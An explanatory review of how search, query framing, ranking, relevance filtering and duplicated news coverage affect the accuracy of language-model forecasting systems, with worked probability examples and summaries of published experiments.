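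Tao and colleagues avoid the ranking problem by saving the search results in the order each provider returned them, which lets them measure retrieval's contribution without hindsight. Gemini's score improved from 0.300 from memory alone to 0.218 with the saved results. The other three models improved by between 0.035 and 0.043, though among these only GPT-5.6 Terra's gain was clearly more than chance. The 14,377 search requests cost only about $130, but the collection has to start before anyone knows the outcomes. It also can't be used to test agentic search, because it contains results only for the queries that a separate model wrote at the time.

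Even with a perfect archive, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. If a backtest in 2025 uses only resolved questions and asks whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, the answer must be No, because a Yes could not have come before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in a way that allows this deduction. A model can make the deduction with or without search, so it mostly distorts the overall score, but it also leaves less room for retrieval to improve the forecasts.

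Live tests, such as Metaculus's tournaments for bots, have none of these leaks. They can also isolate the contribution of search, as Bridgewater's test of August 2025 did by running the same system with and without it. But a live test long enough to cover slow-moving questions might end after the model was obsolete. Backtests avoid that wait, though they are losing some of this advantage. Paleka and colleagues show that knowledge cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, which leaves fewer resolved questions that a new model hasn't already seen in training, and most of those resolved quickly.

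## How do the search queries frame the question?

The search results that Tao and colleagues saved to avoid hindsight cover only the queries that a model wrote at the time. A different model, or the same model with a different prompt, would have written other queries and read other articles. A forecasting system therefore first selects what counts as relevant when it writes its queries. In one-shot retrieval, it does this before reading any articles, using only the text of the question and whatever the model learned in training about similar questions.

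### What the prompt leaves to the model

Halawi and colleagues published both prompts that their system uses to write search queries. Each contains the question, its background and an instruction to write an exact number of short queries. One states that the purpose is to gather information "that could influence the forecast". The other includes an instruction to write sub-questions first.

The prompts give almost no other guidance. Neither mentions base rates or the need for evidence on both sides. For the Starship question, GPT-4 had to choose whether to look up the frozen valve, the weather in Texas, or how long rockets usually take to fly after a cancelled launch. Both prompts also leave out the resolution criteria and the dates, which the forecasting model gets after the search is over.

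Halawi and colleagues chose these prompts by running each candidate's queries and comparing how relevant a model rated the retrieved articles. To save time, they did not test how each prompt affected the forecasts. Two prompts scored about equally well and produced queries that hardly overlapped, so the system uses both.

That was a sensible decision, but the relevance score is a limited guide. Two nearly separate sets of queries got the same score, and one of them could have led to much better forecasts. The score is probably also higher for queries that stay close to the wording of the question. An article about delays after cancelled launches might never mention Starship, and a rater judging topical fit could mark it down even if it contained the best base rate available.

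### Searching by who is involved

*OpenEP* (Guan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues that models left to write their own sub-questions overlook how events develop through the people and institutions involved. The paper's system searches in rounds, starting with the original question. It drops irrelevant articles and extracts the "stakeholders" from the rest. A model then writes new questions about those stakeholders, and the system searches again.

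One example question is which country China will next grant a visa exemption. A search for the stakeholders, who include China and its premier, finds a report that Poland's president is about to visit. The system also looks for similar past events. It replaces names with roles, so that Australia becomes "country" and Premier Li Qiang becomes "government official", and writes further questions from the roles. That search finds an earlier visit to Thailand that ended in a visa agreement, which suggests Poland as an answer.

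Guan and colleagues tested this on 869 questions in Chinese and 114 in English, written in June and July 2024. Most answers were free text rather than probabilities, and GPT-4 graded them on what we can treat as a scale from 0 to 100. On the Chinese questions, removing the stakeholders lowered the score from 46.95 to 44.28 with GPT-3.5, and from 46.27 to 42.80 with the Chinese model GLM-4. Removing the similar events lowered the scores by about half as much or less.

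The paper also compares searching with the original question alone to searching with questions that a model wrote from it, much as Halawi's system does. The model's questions improved results by 1.3 to 3.7 points in all seven combinations of model and language, which is some evidence that the choice of queries affects predictions. But the gains are small, the paper gives no error bars for them, and GPT-4's grades agreed only moderately with human grades (a correlation of about 0.45 on 50 predictions).

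The stakeholder method can also miss stakeholders, because it writes new queries only for those mentioned in the first round of articles. The similar events don't provide a base rate either, because a search for visits and visa agreements will easily find the trip to Thailand, but news articles are unlikely to report that a trip produced no agreement. Without counting both kinds of trip, a forecaster can't tell how often such visits lead to an agreement.

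### One question, three sets of queries

Suppose a model is asked on 1 January, "Will the finance minister leave office by 31 March?" According to the question's background, a newspaper has accused the minister of hiding a consulting contract. The model could reasonably write any of these sets of queries.

| Theme | Queries | Articles they would return | Considerations they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
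| Pressure to resign | "finance minister resignation calls"; "finance minister contract inquiry"; "finance minister no-confidence vote" | Opposition statements, editorials, reports on the inquiry | How often such calls come to nothing; whether the prime minister can afford to lose the minister |
| Usual time in office | "list of finance ministers since 1990"; "average tenure finance minister"; "how long do finance ministers last" | Encyclopedia lists, political science papers, profiles of former ministers | The contract, the inquiry and anything else that is new this winter |
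| Reasons to stay | "prime minister backs finance minister"; "finance minister budget speech date"; "finance minister rules out resigning" | Statements of support, the budget timetable, interviews with the minister | Support that has drained away in private; the date of the inquiry's report |

The queries about time in office supply the prior odds, and the queries about pressure and reasons to stay supply likelihood ratios. Suppose that finance ministers in this country last 30 months on average. If the risk of leaving were the same every month, the chance of leaving within three months would be 1 − (29/30)³, or 9.7%. Suppose also that the combined likelihood ratio is 4 for the articles about pressure and 1/3 for those about reasons to stay. Starting from 9.7%, a model that reads only about the pressure rises to 30%, and one that reads only the reasons to stay falls to 3%. A model that reads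 both sets of articles ends up at 12%.

In practice, the model that reads only about the pressure may do worse than that, because it has to guess the prior. If it guesses 30%, its forecast will be 63%.

Even within one set of articles, the obvious reading of an article can be wrong. A search for "prime minister backs finance minister" may find a statement of support, but prime ministers seldom declare their confidence in a minister whose job is safe. The statement may therefore be weak evidence that the minister will stay, and may even be a sign that the job is at risk.

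Searching for history can also mislead. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, describes a question about whether the 2025 election for mayor of New York would reach 1.3 million ballots. No mayoral general election had done so since 2001, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 gave a probability of 25%. FutureSearch reports that turnout was 2.2 million. The earlier elections had been uncompetitive, but in 2025 an independent candidate was courting voters whom the closed primary had shut out, and turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections. A search limited to turnout in past general elections would miss these reasons to expect a different result. The queries about ministers' usual time in office could fail in the same way if this scandal is unlike earlier ones.

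The nine queries about the minister also omit ways of leaving office that don't involve personal disgrace. The minister might move to the foreign ministry in a reshuffle, or an election in early March might replace the whole cabinet. If the resolution criteria count any departure, these possibilities could matter more than the contract. A model that writes queries without seeing the criteria, as in Halawi's system, can easily take "leave" in the question to mean "resign".

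*One Shot Is Not Enough*, a 2026 blog post by Berman, describes a search that found accurate information of the wrong kind. Berman is a hobbyist with a bot in Metaculus's AI forecasting tournament. The bot had to forecast whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least ten new cases between 24 February and 1 May 2026. Its one-shot search found the total for recent years, about 65 to 75 cases per term. The bot worked out a weekly rate, multiplied it by nine and a half weeks, got an estimate of 15 to 18 new cases, and gave a probability of 76.4%.

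But the rate at which the court accepts cases varies by season. Berman thinks someone who went through its published lists year by year would have forecast 10% to 15%. With two weeks left, the court had accepted three cases. The bot looked for a base rate but found annual totals, while the question depended on what happens in spring. Better queries alone might not have helped, because the bot couldn't follow links or read the court's lists, which are published as PDFs.

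### When the first results supply the next query

An agentic search can recover from a bad first query, but the model draws on the first results for the names and words in its next query. Suppose two runs on the minister question both begin with "finance minister news". In one run, the top article names the official in charge of the inquiry. The model searches for that official, then for the date the report is due, then for other ministers who lost their jobs over such reports. In the other run, the top article is about the deficit, so the model searches for the budget, then its timetable, then the coalition's votes on it. Each step is reasonable, but after four queries the model has read about a scandal in one run and fiscal policy in the other.

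The same query can return different articles. *DR Tulu* (2025), a report on an AI research agent, includes a test that sent 100 queries to Google twice. The results differed noticeably even when the two requests were almost simultaneous, and differed more when they were a week apart. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which tests search agents on factual questions, warns that two runs of one agent may therefore take different paths, even when both end at the right answer. Factual searches can converge because some page contains the answer, but no such page exists yet for a forecasting question, so two runs can reach different conclusions that are each plausible.

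*Explore Before Committing* (2026) distinguishes steps where the next lookup is obvious from steps where several directions are plausible. According to the paper, most research agents follow a single path even when several are plausible. It proposes gathering evidence on several directions before choosing one. The paper covers questions with known answers, but a question about a minister's future probably starts with several plausible directions.

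In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested how hard it is for a model to abandon an unproductive line of search. They used small invented worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and organizations, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Xiao and Yu gave nine models a record of ten unproductive search steps and let them continue. For comparison, they had the same models continue from an equally long record of neutral work.

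Eight of the nine models were less likely to change direction after the dead end. For seven of them the difference was modest, between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, the open-weight model Qwen3-Next, found a productive direction in 87% of trials after neutral work but in only 23.5% after the dead end. So getting stuck seems to depend heavily on the model, at least in questions with one correct answer and a clear wrong approach. A forecasting agent may get less warning, because articles about the scandal are relevant to the minister's future and nothing marks them as a dead end.

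In Alur and colleagues' system, each agent searches independently. The researchers call the divergence between the agents' paths "both a bug and a feature", since agents on different paths can find different evidence. They attribute the instability of single runs to missing information, agents that fix on a wrong base rate, and occasional outliers from the model's randomness.

Their scores allow a rough estimate of how far apart the runs are. If runs on a question are independent, averaging n of them improves the expected Brier score by

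variance between runs × (1 − 1/n)

On ForecastBench, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. The difference of 0.0042 implies a variance between runs of about 0.0047, so a typical run was about 7 percentage points from the average of many runs. (Another table in the same report lists the single-run score as 0.1199, which would make the distance 8 points.) This spread reflects differences in reasoning as well as in search. It may be larger on newsworthy questions, since most of ForecastBench's questions come from datasets. The runs could also have disagreed completely on a few questions, even if they typically differed from the average by only 7 points.

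### Why Berman's forecasts began to agree

Berman rebuilt the bot after the Supreme Court question. It now lists the uncertainties that matter to each question, plans a search for each uncertainty, and revises the plan as it reads. Ten model runs then make forecasts, and a supervisor steps in if they differ by more than a set amount. The supervisor stepped in on 21% of questions with one-shot search and, according to Berman, on 6% with the new agentic search.

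In Berman's bot, only one agent searches. Its findings can run to 25,000 words, and another model condenses them into a brief that all ten forecasters read. The fall from 21% to 6% therefore measures agreement among forecasters who read the same brief. It doesn't show whether ten separate searches would have agreed, so it doesn't contradict the claim that agentic runs diverge. If the one search had covered the scandal but not the budget, all ten forecasts would have reflected that.

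Berman worries about this too, and suspects that the research is "herding them toward one possible conclusion". The fall in disagreement is too large to be chance, with about 300 questions before the change and 300 after. But the questions were different, and an easier set would also have produced less disagreement. The bot's median peer score rose by more than 70%, but that comparison also uses different questions, and Berman leaves open whether the bot's forecasts have improved.

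### Queries that presuppose the answer

A query such as "why the finance minister will resign" assumes an outcome. A second experiment by Xiao and Yu comes close to testing the effect of such assumptions. Before the search began, the user suggested a wrong answer. The documents for and against it were equal in number and used different vocabulary. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the search returned any document supporting the correct answer, whether the model opened one, and whether it answered correctly.

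| Model | Fall in searches that found counter-evidence | Fall in trials that opened it | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 points | 55.0 points | 43.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

For OpenAI's two models, most of the loss of accuracy seems to have come from their search queries. Qwen3-Next usually still found the counter-evidence but often didn't open it, while MiniMax usually opened it but still got more answers wrong. Three Claude models, Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, showed no detectable effect.

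The OpenAI models' queries may have favored confirming evidence, but Xiao and Yu can't separate a preference for one side from simple repetition of the suggested name. Luna tended to repeat that name in its queries, and the search tool matches keywords, so those queries would bring up documents that also contained it. A search engine that matches by meaning might reduce the effect of repetition, though it would still respond to a query that asked for one side.

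This experiment tested question answering, not forecasting. Most forecasting systems don't have a user who suggests the outcome, and the effects were smaller and less consistent when the models formed their own hypothesis. However, a forecasting question still names one outcome. If a model is asked "Will the finance minister leave office?" and searches with the word "leave", it will find more articles about departures than about ministers staying in their jobs.

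The wording of the question can also affect how a model reads what it finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions worded neutrally, to agree with the true answer, or to presuppose the opposite. The models did best when the wording agreed with the truth and worst when it presupposed the opposite, often even when they were given helpful documents. Unlike forecasts, these questions had known answers, and the wording was in the user's question, not in a search query the model wrote. One could easily test forecasts in a similar way by asking some runs whether the minister will leave by 31 March and others whether the minister will stay through that date. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, and any gap would show how much the wording mattered.

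The choice of query language can also affect what a search finds. Halawi's English-only search would probably find foreign correspondents' reports of a scandal in a country with few English-language outlets, but it might miss that country's budget timetable. Guan and colleagues used both Chinese and English, but on different questions, so their scores can't show how switching languages would change the prediction for any one question.

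### Do varied queries cancel out?

Every search query frames the question in some way, even if a system sends the original question to the search engine unchanged. In Guan and colleagues' tests, sending the unchanged question did worse than letting a model write more questions. It is more practical to use many varied queries, in the hope that their slants cancel, than to look for a neutral one.

Averaging several runs sometimes offsets the differences between their queries. If three runs each use one of the sets of queries about the minister, they forecast 30%, 10% and 3%. The average is 14%, close to the 12% that the full evidence supports. Alur and colleagues benefited from averaging ten runs, which is consistent with this. But the average depends on the mix of queries. If two of the three runs had searched for pressure to resign and the third for reasons to stay, it would have been 21%.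 Since the background mentions a scandal, a model may well write most of its queries about the scandal.

The result also depends on whether the system combines the articles or the forecasts. Suppose one document should lower a forecast from 50% to 10%, and each of five independent runs has a 40% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one run finds it is 92%, and if the system pools the articles before forecasting, one find is enough for the model to be able to use the document. If each run instead makes its own forecast and two of the five find the document, the average is 34%. Halawi's system pools the results of its queries, though the document must still pass the relevance filter. Alur's system averages the runs' forecasts, but a supervisor can also search again to settle disagreements.

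Neither method helps when every query misses a relevant consideration. Suppose there is an election in early March, and the full evidence supports a 60% chance that the minister will be gone by the end of the month. None of the nine queries is about an election, so the three runs still average 14%. Averaging more runs can't correct an omission that they all share, and a supervisor that steps in only when forecasts disagree might miss the error.

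## How does ranking decide what the model reads?

A good query can match thousands of articles, but the model will read only a few. The search engine ranks the matches, and the system takes a certain number from the top. Then, based on short previews, either the model chooses which articles to open or a filter selects which ones to pass on. The order of the remaining texts in the model's input may also affect the forecast.

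*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent agent of the same name. The agent is based on the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air and searches an archive of 18.8 million English-language news articles. It selects articles differently from Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system.

| Selection | Halawi and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order of results | Each news service's default | Similarity to the query |
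| Results per query | Ten from each of two services | Five, unless the agent asks for more |
| Preview | Title and first 250 words | Title, web address, date, score and about 280 characters |
| Who judges the preview | A cheaper model, which rates its relevance | The agent, which decides what to open |
| What the forecasting model reads | Up to fifteen summaries of at most 100 words | Every preview, plus the text of each opened article |
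| Order in the input | Most relevant first | The order in which the agent found them |

Disadvantages at each step can multiply into a larger one. Suppose a headline story has a 90% chance of appearing in the results and, if it appears, an 80% chance of being opened. For a table of statistics, the chances are 30% and 40%. The model then reads the story 72% of the time and the table 12% of the time. The story is six times as likely to be read because it is three times as likely to be listed and, once listed, twice as likely to be opened.

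### Similarity search and the top five

AlphaBet's search compares texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search computes an embedding for the query and returns the articles whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness between two lists a and b is cosine similarity:

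cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Embedding search can match different words with similar meanings, such as "walkout" and "strike". But it mostly measures whether two texts are about the same topic, so "the strike will go ahead" and "the strike will not go ahead" would probably get similar embeddings, although they support opposite forecasts.

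The agent can ask for more than five results, and its instructions suggest doing so to judge how much coverage there is. If it doesn't, it never sees the sixth article, even if that article scored only slightly lower than the fifth. It also can't reach the sixth article through a link, because it can open only articles that its own searches have listed. Before its forecasting training, the model averaged 12.4 tool calls per forecast. Even if every call had been a search that returned five new articles, it would have seen only 62 previews per forecast.

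The agent also sees each article's similarity score, which measures only how well the article matches the query. A model could mistake the score for a measure of importance.

### What a preview leaves out

A 280-character preview is about 45 words. The articles in one of Halawi's tests averaged roughly 820 words, so such a preview would show about a twentieth of a typical one. AlphaBet instructs the agent to open articles liberally, especially when the preview looks decisive or nearly so.

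That advice is sensible, but it works best when the preview includes some hint of the important detail. Suppose an article begins with a union's threat to strike and mentions twelve paragraphs later that the strike fund is empty. An agent that reads about the threat in the preview has no particular reason to look further, so the threat can affect its forecast without the agent ever learning that the fund is empty.

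### The relevance rating and its cut-off

Halawi's relevance filter drops every article rated 3 or lower out of 6, including those rated "somewhat relevant", the label for a 3. Halawi and colleagues say they did not try to optimize this cut-off or the wording of the rating prompt.

The choice of cut-off matters because many articles fall close to it. With the best search prompts, articles were rated about 3.1 on average, and those that passed averaged about 4.4. If all ratings were whole numbers, at least 60% of the articles that passed were rated exactly 4. Raising the cut-off by one point would have removed them, and ordering articles by rating leaves many of them tied.

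In their test on 169 articles, Halawi and colleagues also tried embedding similarity as a filter, with the cut-off set so that it kept the same share of the relevant articles as the rating model. The rating model was the better filter, since 65% of the articles it kept were relevant by GPT-4's standard, compared with 54% for embedding similarity. The test doesn't show whether the articles improve the forecast.

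In 16% of the test forecasts, the system found fewer than five relevant articles. The limit of fifteen summaries made no difference in those cases, so the relevance cut-off alone determined which articles reached the forecasting model.

### Relevant but uninformative

Suppose someone asks a model on 1 June whether dockworkers at a large port will strike by 30 June. With no evidence yet, the model starts from 50%, or odds of 1. A search finds five articles. The relevance ratings and likelihood ratios below are invented.

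| Article | Relevance rating | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A. Union leader threatens dock strike by 30 June | 6 | 5/4 |
| B. Shipping rates rise on fears of dock strike | 5 | 3/2 |
| C. What a dock strike would cost local shops | 5 | 1 |
| D. Port pay talks to resume on Thursday as planned | 3 | 1/2 |
| E. How port labour disputes have ended since 1995 | 2 | 1/4 |

Article A nearly repeats the question, but it is only weak evidence because union leaders make threats in many disputes that end in a settlement. A newspaper might publish C whether or not a strike was coming. D reports that nothing has changed, which makes a strike less likely because a union about to walk out would often have left the talks. E is a table showing that one in five such disputes led to a strike. This is a base rate, not evidence about this particular dispute, but it lowers a model's forecast from 50% to 20%,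 just as a likelihood ratio of 1/4 would.

We rank the articles by diagnosticity, measured by how far each article's ratio is from 1 in either direction, so a ratio of 1/4 counts as much as a ratio of 4.

| What the model reads | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three highest relevance ratings (A, B, C) | 5/4 × 3/2 × 1 | 1.875 | 65% |
| Three most diagnostic (E, D, B) | 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/2 | 0.188 | 16% |
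| All five | 5/4 × 3/2 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 | 0.234 | 19% |

If 19% is the correct probability, the forecast of 65% has an expected Brier score of about 0.37, compared with 0.15 for the forecast of 16%. Giving the model room for all five articles wouldn't help if the system used Halawi's cut-off, which would drop D and E before the model saw them.

A good rating model might identify E as useful and give it a 5. Halawi's prompt doesn't define "relevant", so the model could interpret it either way. But with only an article's title and first 250 words, it is easier to identify the subject than to estimate how much the article should change the forecast.

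Ranking by diagnosticity has problems too. It requires estimating the likelihood ratios first, which is a large part of forecasting. It also scores each article separately, so the articles with the highest scores aren't always the best set. If five newspapers printed the table of past disputes, all five copies would rank above D, even though the last four add nothing.

### Does the order in the input matter?

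After choosing the texts, the system has to order them, and an early study suggested that the order affects how well models use them. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer. The models generally did best when that document was near the beginning or end, and worse when it was in the middle.

Those models are now several generations old, and the task was to find a single fact. A forecaster has to weigh many facts, so even a model that finds every fact in its input could give too much weight to whatever comes first.

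Halawi and colleagues ordered article summaries by relevance or by date and gave the model 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 of them. Fifteen summaries ordered by relevance gave the best Brier score, 0.177, and twenty did about as well. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because if thirty articles pass the filter and the model gets fifteen summaries, changing the order also changes which fifteen it gets.

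A cleaner test would give a model the same articles in several random orders and compare the forecasts. Ye and colleagues already have suitable articles, since they saved the ones their agents found and had other models forecast from them without searching. If order matters, averaging forecasts over several random orders would reduce its effect.

### Ranking articles by how much they help

A system can measure whether reading an article makes forecasts more accurate, instead of judging whether the article is relevant. Two papers do this for time series, which are numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as electricity demand every half hour.

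In *From News to Forecast*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write and apply its own rules for selecting news. A second model, trained on past numbers paired with the selected news, then made the forecasts. GPT-4 Turbo compared these with the actual values, looked for news it had missed, and revised its rules for the next round. The table shows how the root mean squared error of the forecasts, which gives extra weight to large misses, changed compared with using no news.

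| Series | All news, unfiltered | First selection | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | +21% | −7% | −17% |
| Exchange rates | +12% | −11% | −13% |
| Traffic | +10% | −2% | −5% |
| Bitcoin price | +4% | +6% | −5% |

For all four series, forecasts made with unfiltered news were worse than those made without news. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the input and the misleading connections that irrelevant articles suggest. The first selection of articles relied only on GPT-4 Turbo's judgment of what would matter, and it also made the bitcoin forecasts worse than using no news. Learning from forecast errors fixed that, but progress was uneven, and in the third round the exchange-rate forecasts were worse than those made without news. The last column shows the best round for each series, so it overstates the benefit if the researchers chose that round by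 its test results.

Some of the selections are barely relevant. For electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, the system picked a report about a train hitting a car at a level crossing. Its rationale was that alternative transport and emergency services would use more power. They might, but the effect on the whole state's demand would be tiny.

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Long News to Accurate Forecast*, calculate a usefulness score for each article. They make the forecast once with the article heavily shortened and once with most of it intact:

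usefulness = (error with heavy shortening − error with light shortening) / error with no news

If the three errors are 110, 100 and 125, the usefulness score is 10/125, or 0.08. After the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a language model learns to predict them from the articles' text. The system then gives articles with higher predicted scores more space in a combined summary.

A second model ranks extra articles by how likely they are to reduce the forecast error. To train it, Liu and colleagues tested every subset of the available articles (1,024 subsets for ten articles). This lets the model learn that a second copy of a story adds little once the first is included. With this ranking, the forecasts reached a target accuracy after an average of 1.67 added articles, compared with 2.22 without it.

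When Liu and colleagues removed the usefulness scores, adding news increased the error by 81% for bitcoin and 10% for traffic compared with no news. With the scores, news reduced the error for all four series. But the version without news was a weak comparison. On electricity demand, N-BEATS, a conventional model that uses only past numbers, had an error of 374.55. The paper gives the full system's error as 372.32 in one place and 381.58 in another, so news may have added nothing there. The full system had a much larger advantage on bitcoin, where its error was 887, against 1,157 for the best conventional model. The two scoring models were trained on news invented by a language model, though the tests used real news.

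An article's usefulness is harder to measure for one-off events. Electricity demand provides a new outcome every half hour, but a question about a strike provides only one, and a single outcome can make a useful article look harmful. A system would need outcomes from many similar questions to learn which kinds of articles help.

### Training the agent to search better

Ye and colleagues score the whole attempt instead of individual articles. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the more successful behavior more likely. AlphaBet trained on 1,028 resolved prediction-market events, with several forecast dates for each event and 16 attempts per date. Attempts that find better evidence tend to score higher, so training can improve the search as well as the reasoning.

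The paper separates these two sources of error. For a yes-or-no question, let A be the probability that the whole archive supports, R the probability that the articles the agent has read support, and F the agent's forecast. Then:

expected Brier score above the ideal = average of (A − R)² + average of (R − F)²

The formula assumes that no information about the outcome leaks in from outside the archive. Better search and ranking reduce the first term, and better use of the articles reduces the second.

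To test whether the search itself had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the agent found before and after training. Four models then made forecasts from each collection without searching. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for every possible answer and run from 0 (best) to 2, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
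|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

All four models did better with the articles the agent found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. Each difference is statistically significant, although all four come from the same 230 events. Two of the models had no part in the training, so the agent hadn't just learned to find articles that suited its own way of reasoning. But the improvement is small compared with the gain of about 0.10 to 0.12 from having any articles at all. Training also improved how the model used the articles, which helped more than finding better ones, with a gain of about 0.06 on the same evidence.

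Training a model on preselected articles may instead make it search less. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with a version of Chandak's method, which supplies a fixed set of passages with each question. When allowed to search, this model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. It scored better than the untrained model on one benchmark and worse on another. Ye and colleagues suggest that it gained less than AlphaBet because it collected less evidence.

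AlphaBet used the same search engine before and after training, so its articles improved because of better queries and better choices about how many results to request and which to open. The experiment can't show how much more a search engine would add if it ranked articles by their usefulness to the forecast.

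## Does heavier news coverage make the model think an event likelier?

A search can only rank what someone has published, and newspapers are far more likely to report that something has changed, or might, than that it has stayed the same. A ceasefire gets headlines when it starts, when someone threatens to break it and when it collapses, but few in the months when it holds. Most forecasting questions ask whether something will change, so the news tends to supply more material for Yes than for No, even if every article is accurate.

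Forecasting questions usually resolve No. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested language models on 500 resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, and only 15% had resolved Yes. One of their prompts includes a reminder that news coverage of a possibility "is not evidence that it will happen". The reminder is useful but goes too far. Rumours that a chief executive is leaving presumably appear more often when the executive really is leaving, so a rumour is some evidence of a departure. The absence of rumours is therefore some evidence against one, but search results don't report that absence.

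Suppose a chief executive has a 15% chance of leaving this quarter. If the executive is about to leave, there is a 60% chance that the press will report a rumour of the departure; otherwise the chance is 20%. Finding a rumour has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and should raise the 15% forecast to 35%. Finding none has a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, and should lower it to 8%. A model that raises its forecast to 35% after a rumour but stays at 15% when it finds none will forecast 20% on average, which is a third too high, even if it reads every article correctly.

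A model can also give too much weight to a lack of news. In a sample from *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), a model forecasting whether a company's leadership will change treats the absence of recent news as a reason for confidence, although the prompt seems to have supplied no news at all. A lack of news is evidence only if a search had a fair chance of finding any rumours of a change.

### One rumour, five articles

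If a second newspaper repeats the rumour about the chief executive and relies on the same anonymous source, the forecast should stay at 35%. But a model that treats the two articles as independent multiplies the odds by 3 a second time.

| Articles repeating the rumour | Odds if treated as independent | Resulting forecast | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.176 × 3 = 0.53 | 35% | 35% |
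| 2 | 0.176 × 3² = 1.59 | 61% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.176 × 3⁵ = 42.9 | 98% | 35% |

If 35% is right, a forecast of 98% has an expected Brier score of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for a forecast of 35%. The number of copies may carry a little information, because editors are probably more willing to reprint a rumour from a reporter they trust. That might justify a forecast slightly above 35%, but not one close to 98%.

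Copies are common in real news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used a program to search 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text. It matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and left out many copies. Most groups of copies involved two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten.

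Metales and colleagues also had an AI assistant sort 150 of the matched pairs by the reason for the match. Two of the researchers labelled 70 of these pairs without seeing its answers and mostly agreed with it. The assistant attributed 52 matches to both outlets running the same news-agency story, 40 to shared ownership, 22 to licensed content such as columns, and 8 to a reproduced press release. Most of the rest were false matches, in which the two pages shared only a login notice or similar text.

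Comparing texts doesn't catch agency stories that a journalist has rewritten. Metales and colleagues tried a second test, which flags an article as a copy if it adds few names or figures to those in an earlier article. The test detected 11 of 63 pairs of real articles that had the same source but different wording. Journalists usually add a few details of their own, which makes the rewritten article look like independent reporting.

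Many reports fall between copying and independence, as when two reporters telephone the same official. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much weight such reports should carry. In their example, each report is right 65% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The table shows the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, and the last column applies these weights to a prior of 15%.

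| Correlation between the reports' accuracy | Equivalent number of independent reports | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 28% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 25% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes about two-thirds of what the second and third reports would have added.

### What retrieval did to three small forecasters

Lu and Zhang wanted to know how far someone could move a forecast by publishing articles, so they first had to measure the effect of ordinary coverage. They collected 17.4 million English-language news articles and, to prevent leakage, dated each one by when a web crawler had saved it. For each question, the search covered the 60 days before the forecast.

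Lu and Zhang's three forecasting systems follow Halawi and colleagues' design but take the median of several forecasts. Two run on Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The ordinary version reads up to ten articles. The version that Lu and Zhang call "calibrated" reads up to five, filters them more strictly for relevance, and uses the prompt with the reminder about coverage. The third system runs on Hermes 3, which has 8 billion parameters. Both models are small, old and far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

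| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen, ordinary, with retrieval | 49% | 0.250 |
| Qwen, calibrated, with retrieval | 39% | 0.184 |
| Hermes, no retrieval | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes, with retrieval | 48% | 0.226 |
| 15% on every question | 15% | 0.127 |
| Market price | – | 0.074 |

Reading the news made both models worse. We can see how by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

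average Brier score = (average forecast − share of Yes)² + variance of (forecast − outcome)

The first part measures whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. For Qwen, this part rose from (0.33 − 0.15)², or 0.032, to (0.49 − 0.15)², or 0.116, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase in error. For Hermes, the overall rise in the forecasts accounts for all of the increase.

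With articles, both models got slightly better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. When we compare one event of each kind, Qwen gave the higher forecast to the one that happened in 71% of pairs without articles and 72% with them. For Hermes, the figure rose from 72% to 75%. The articles evidently contained useful information, but reading them also raised the forecasts for events that never happened.

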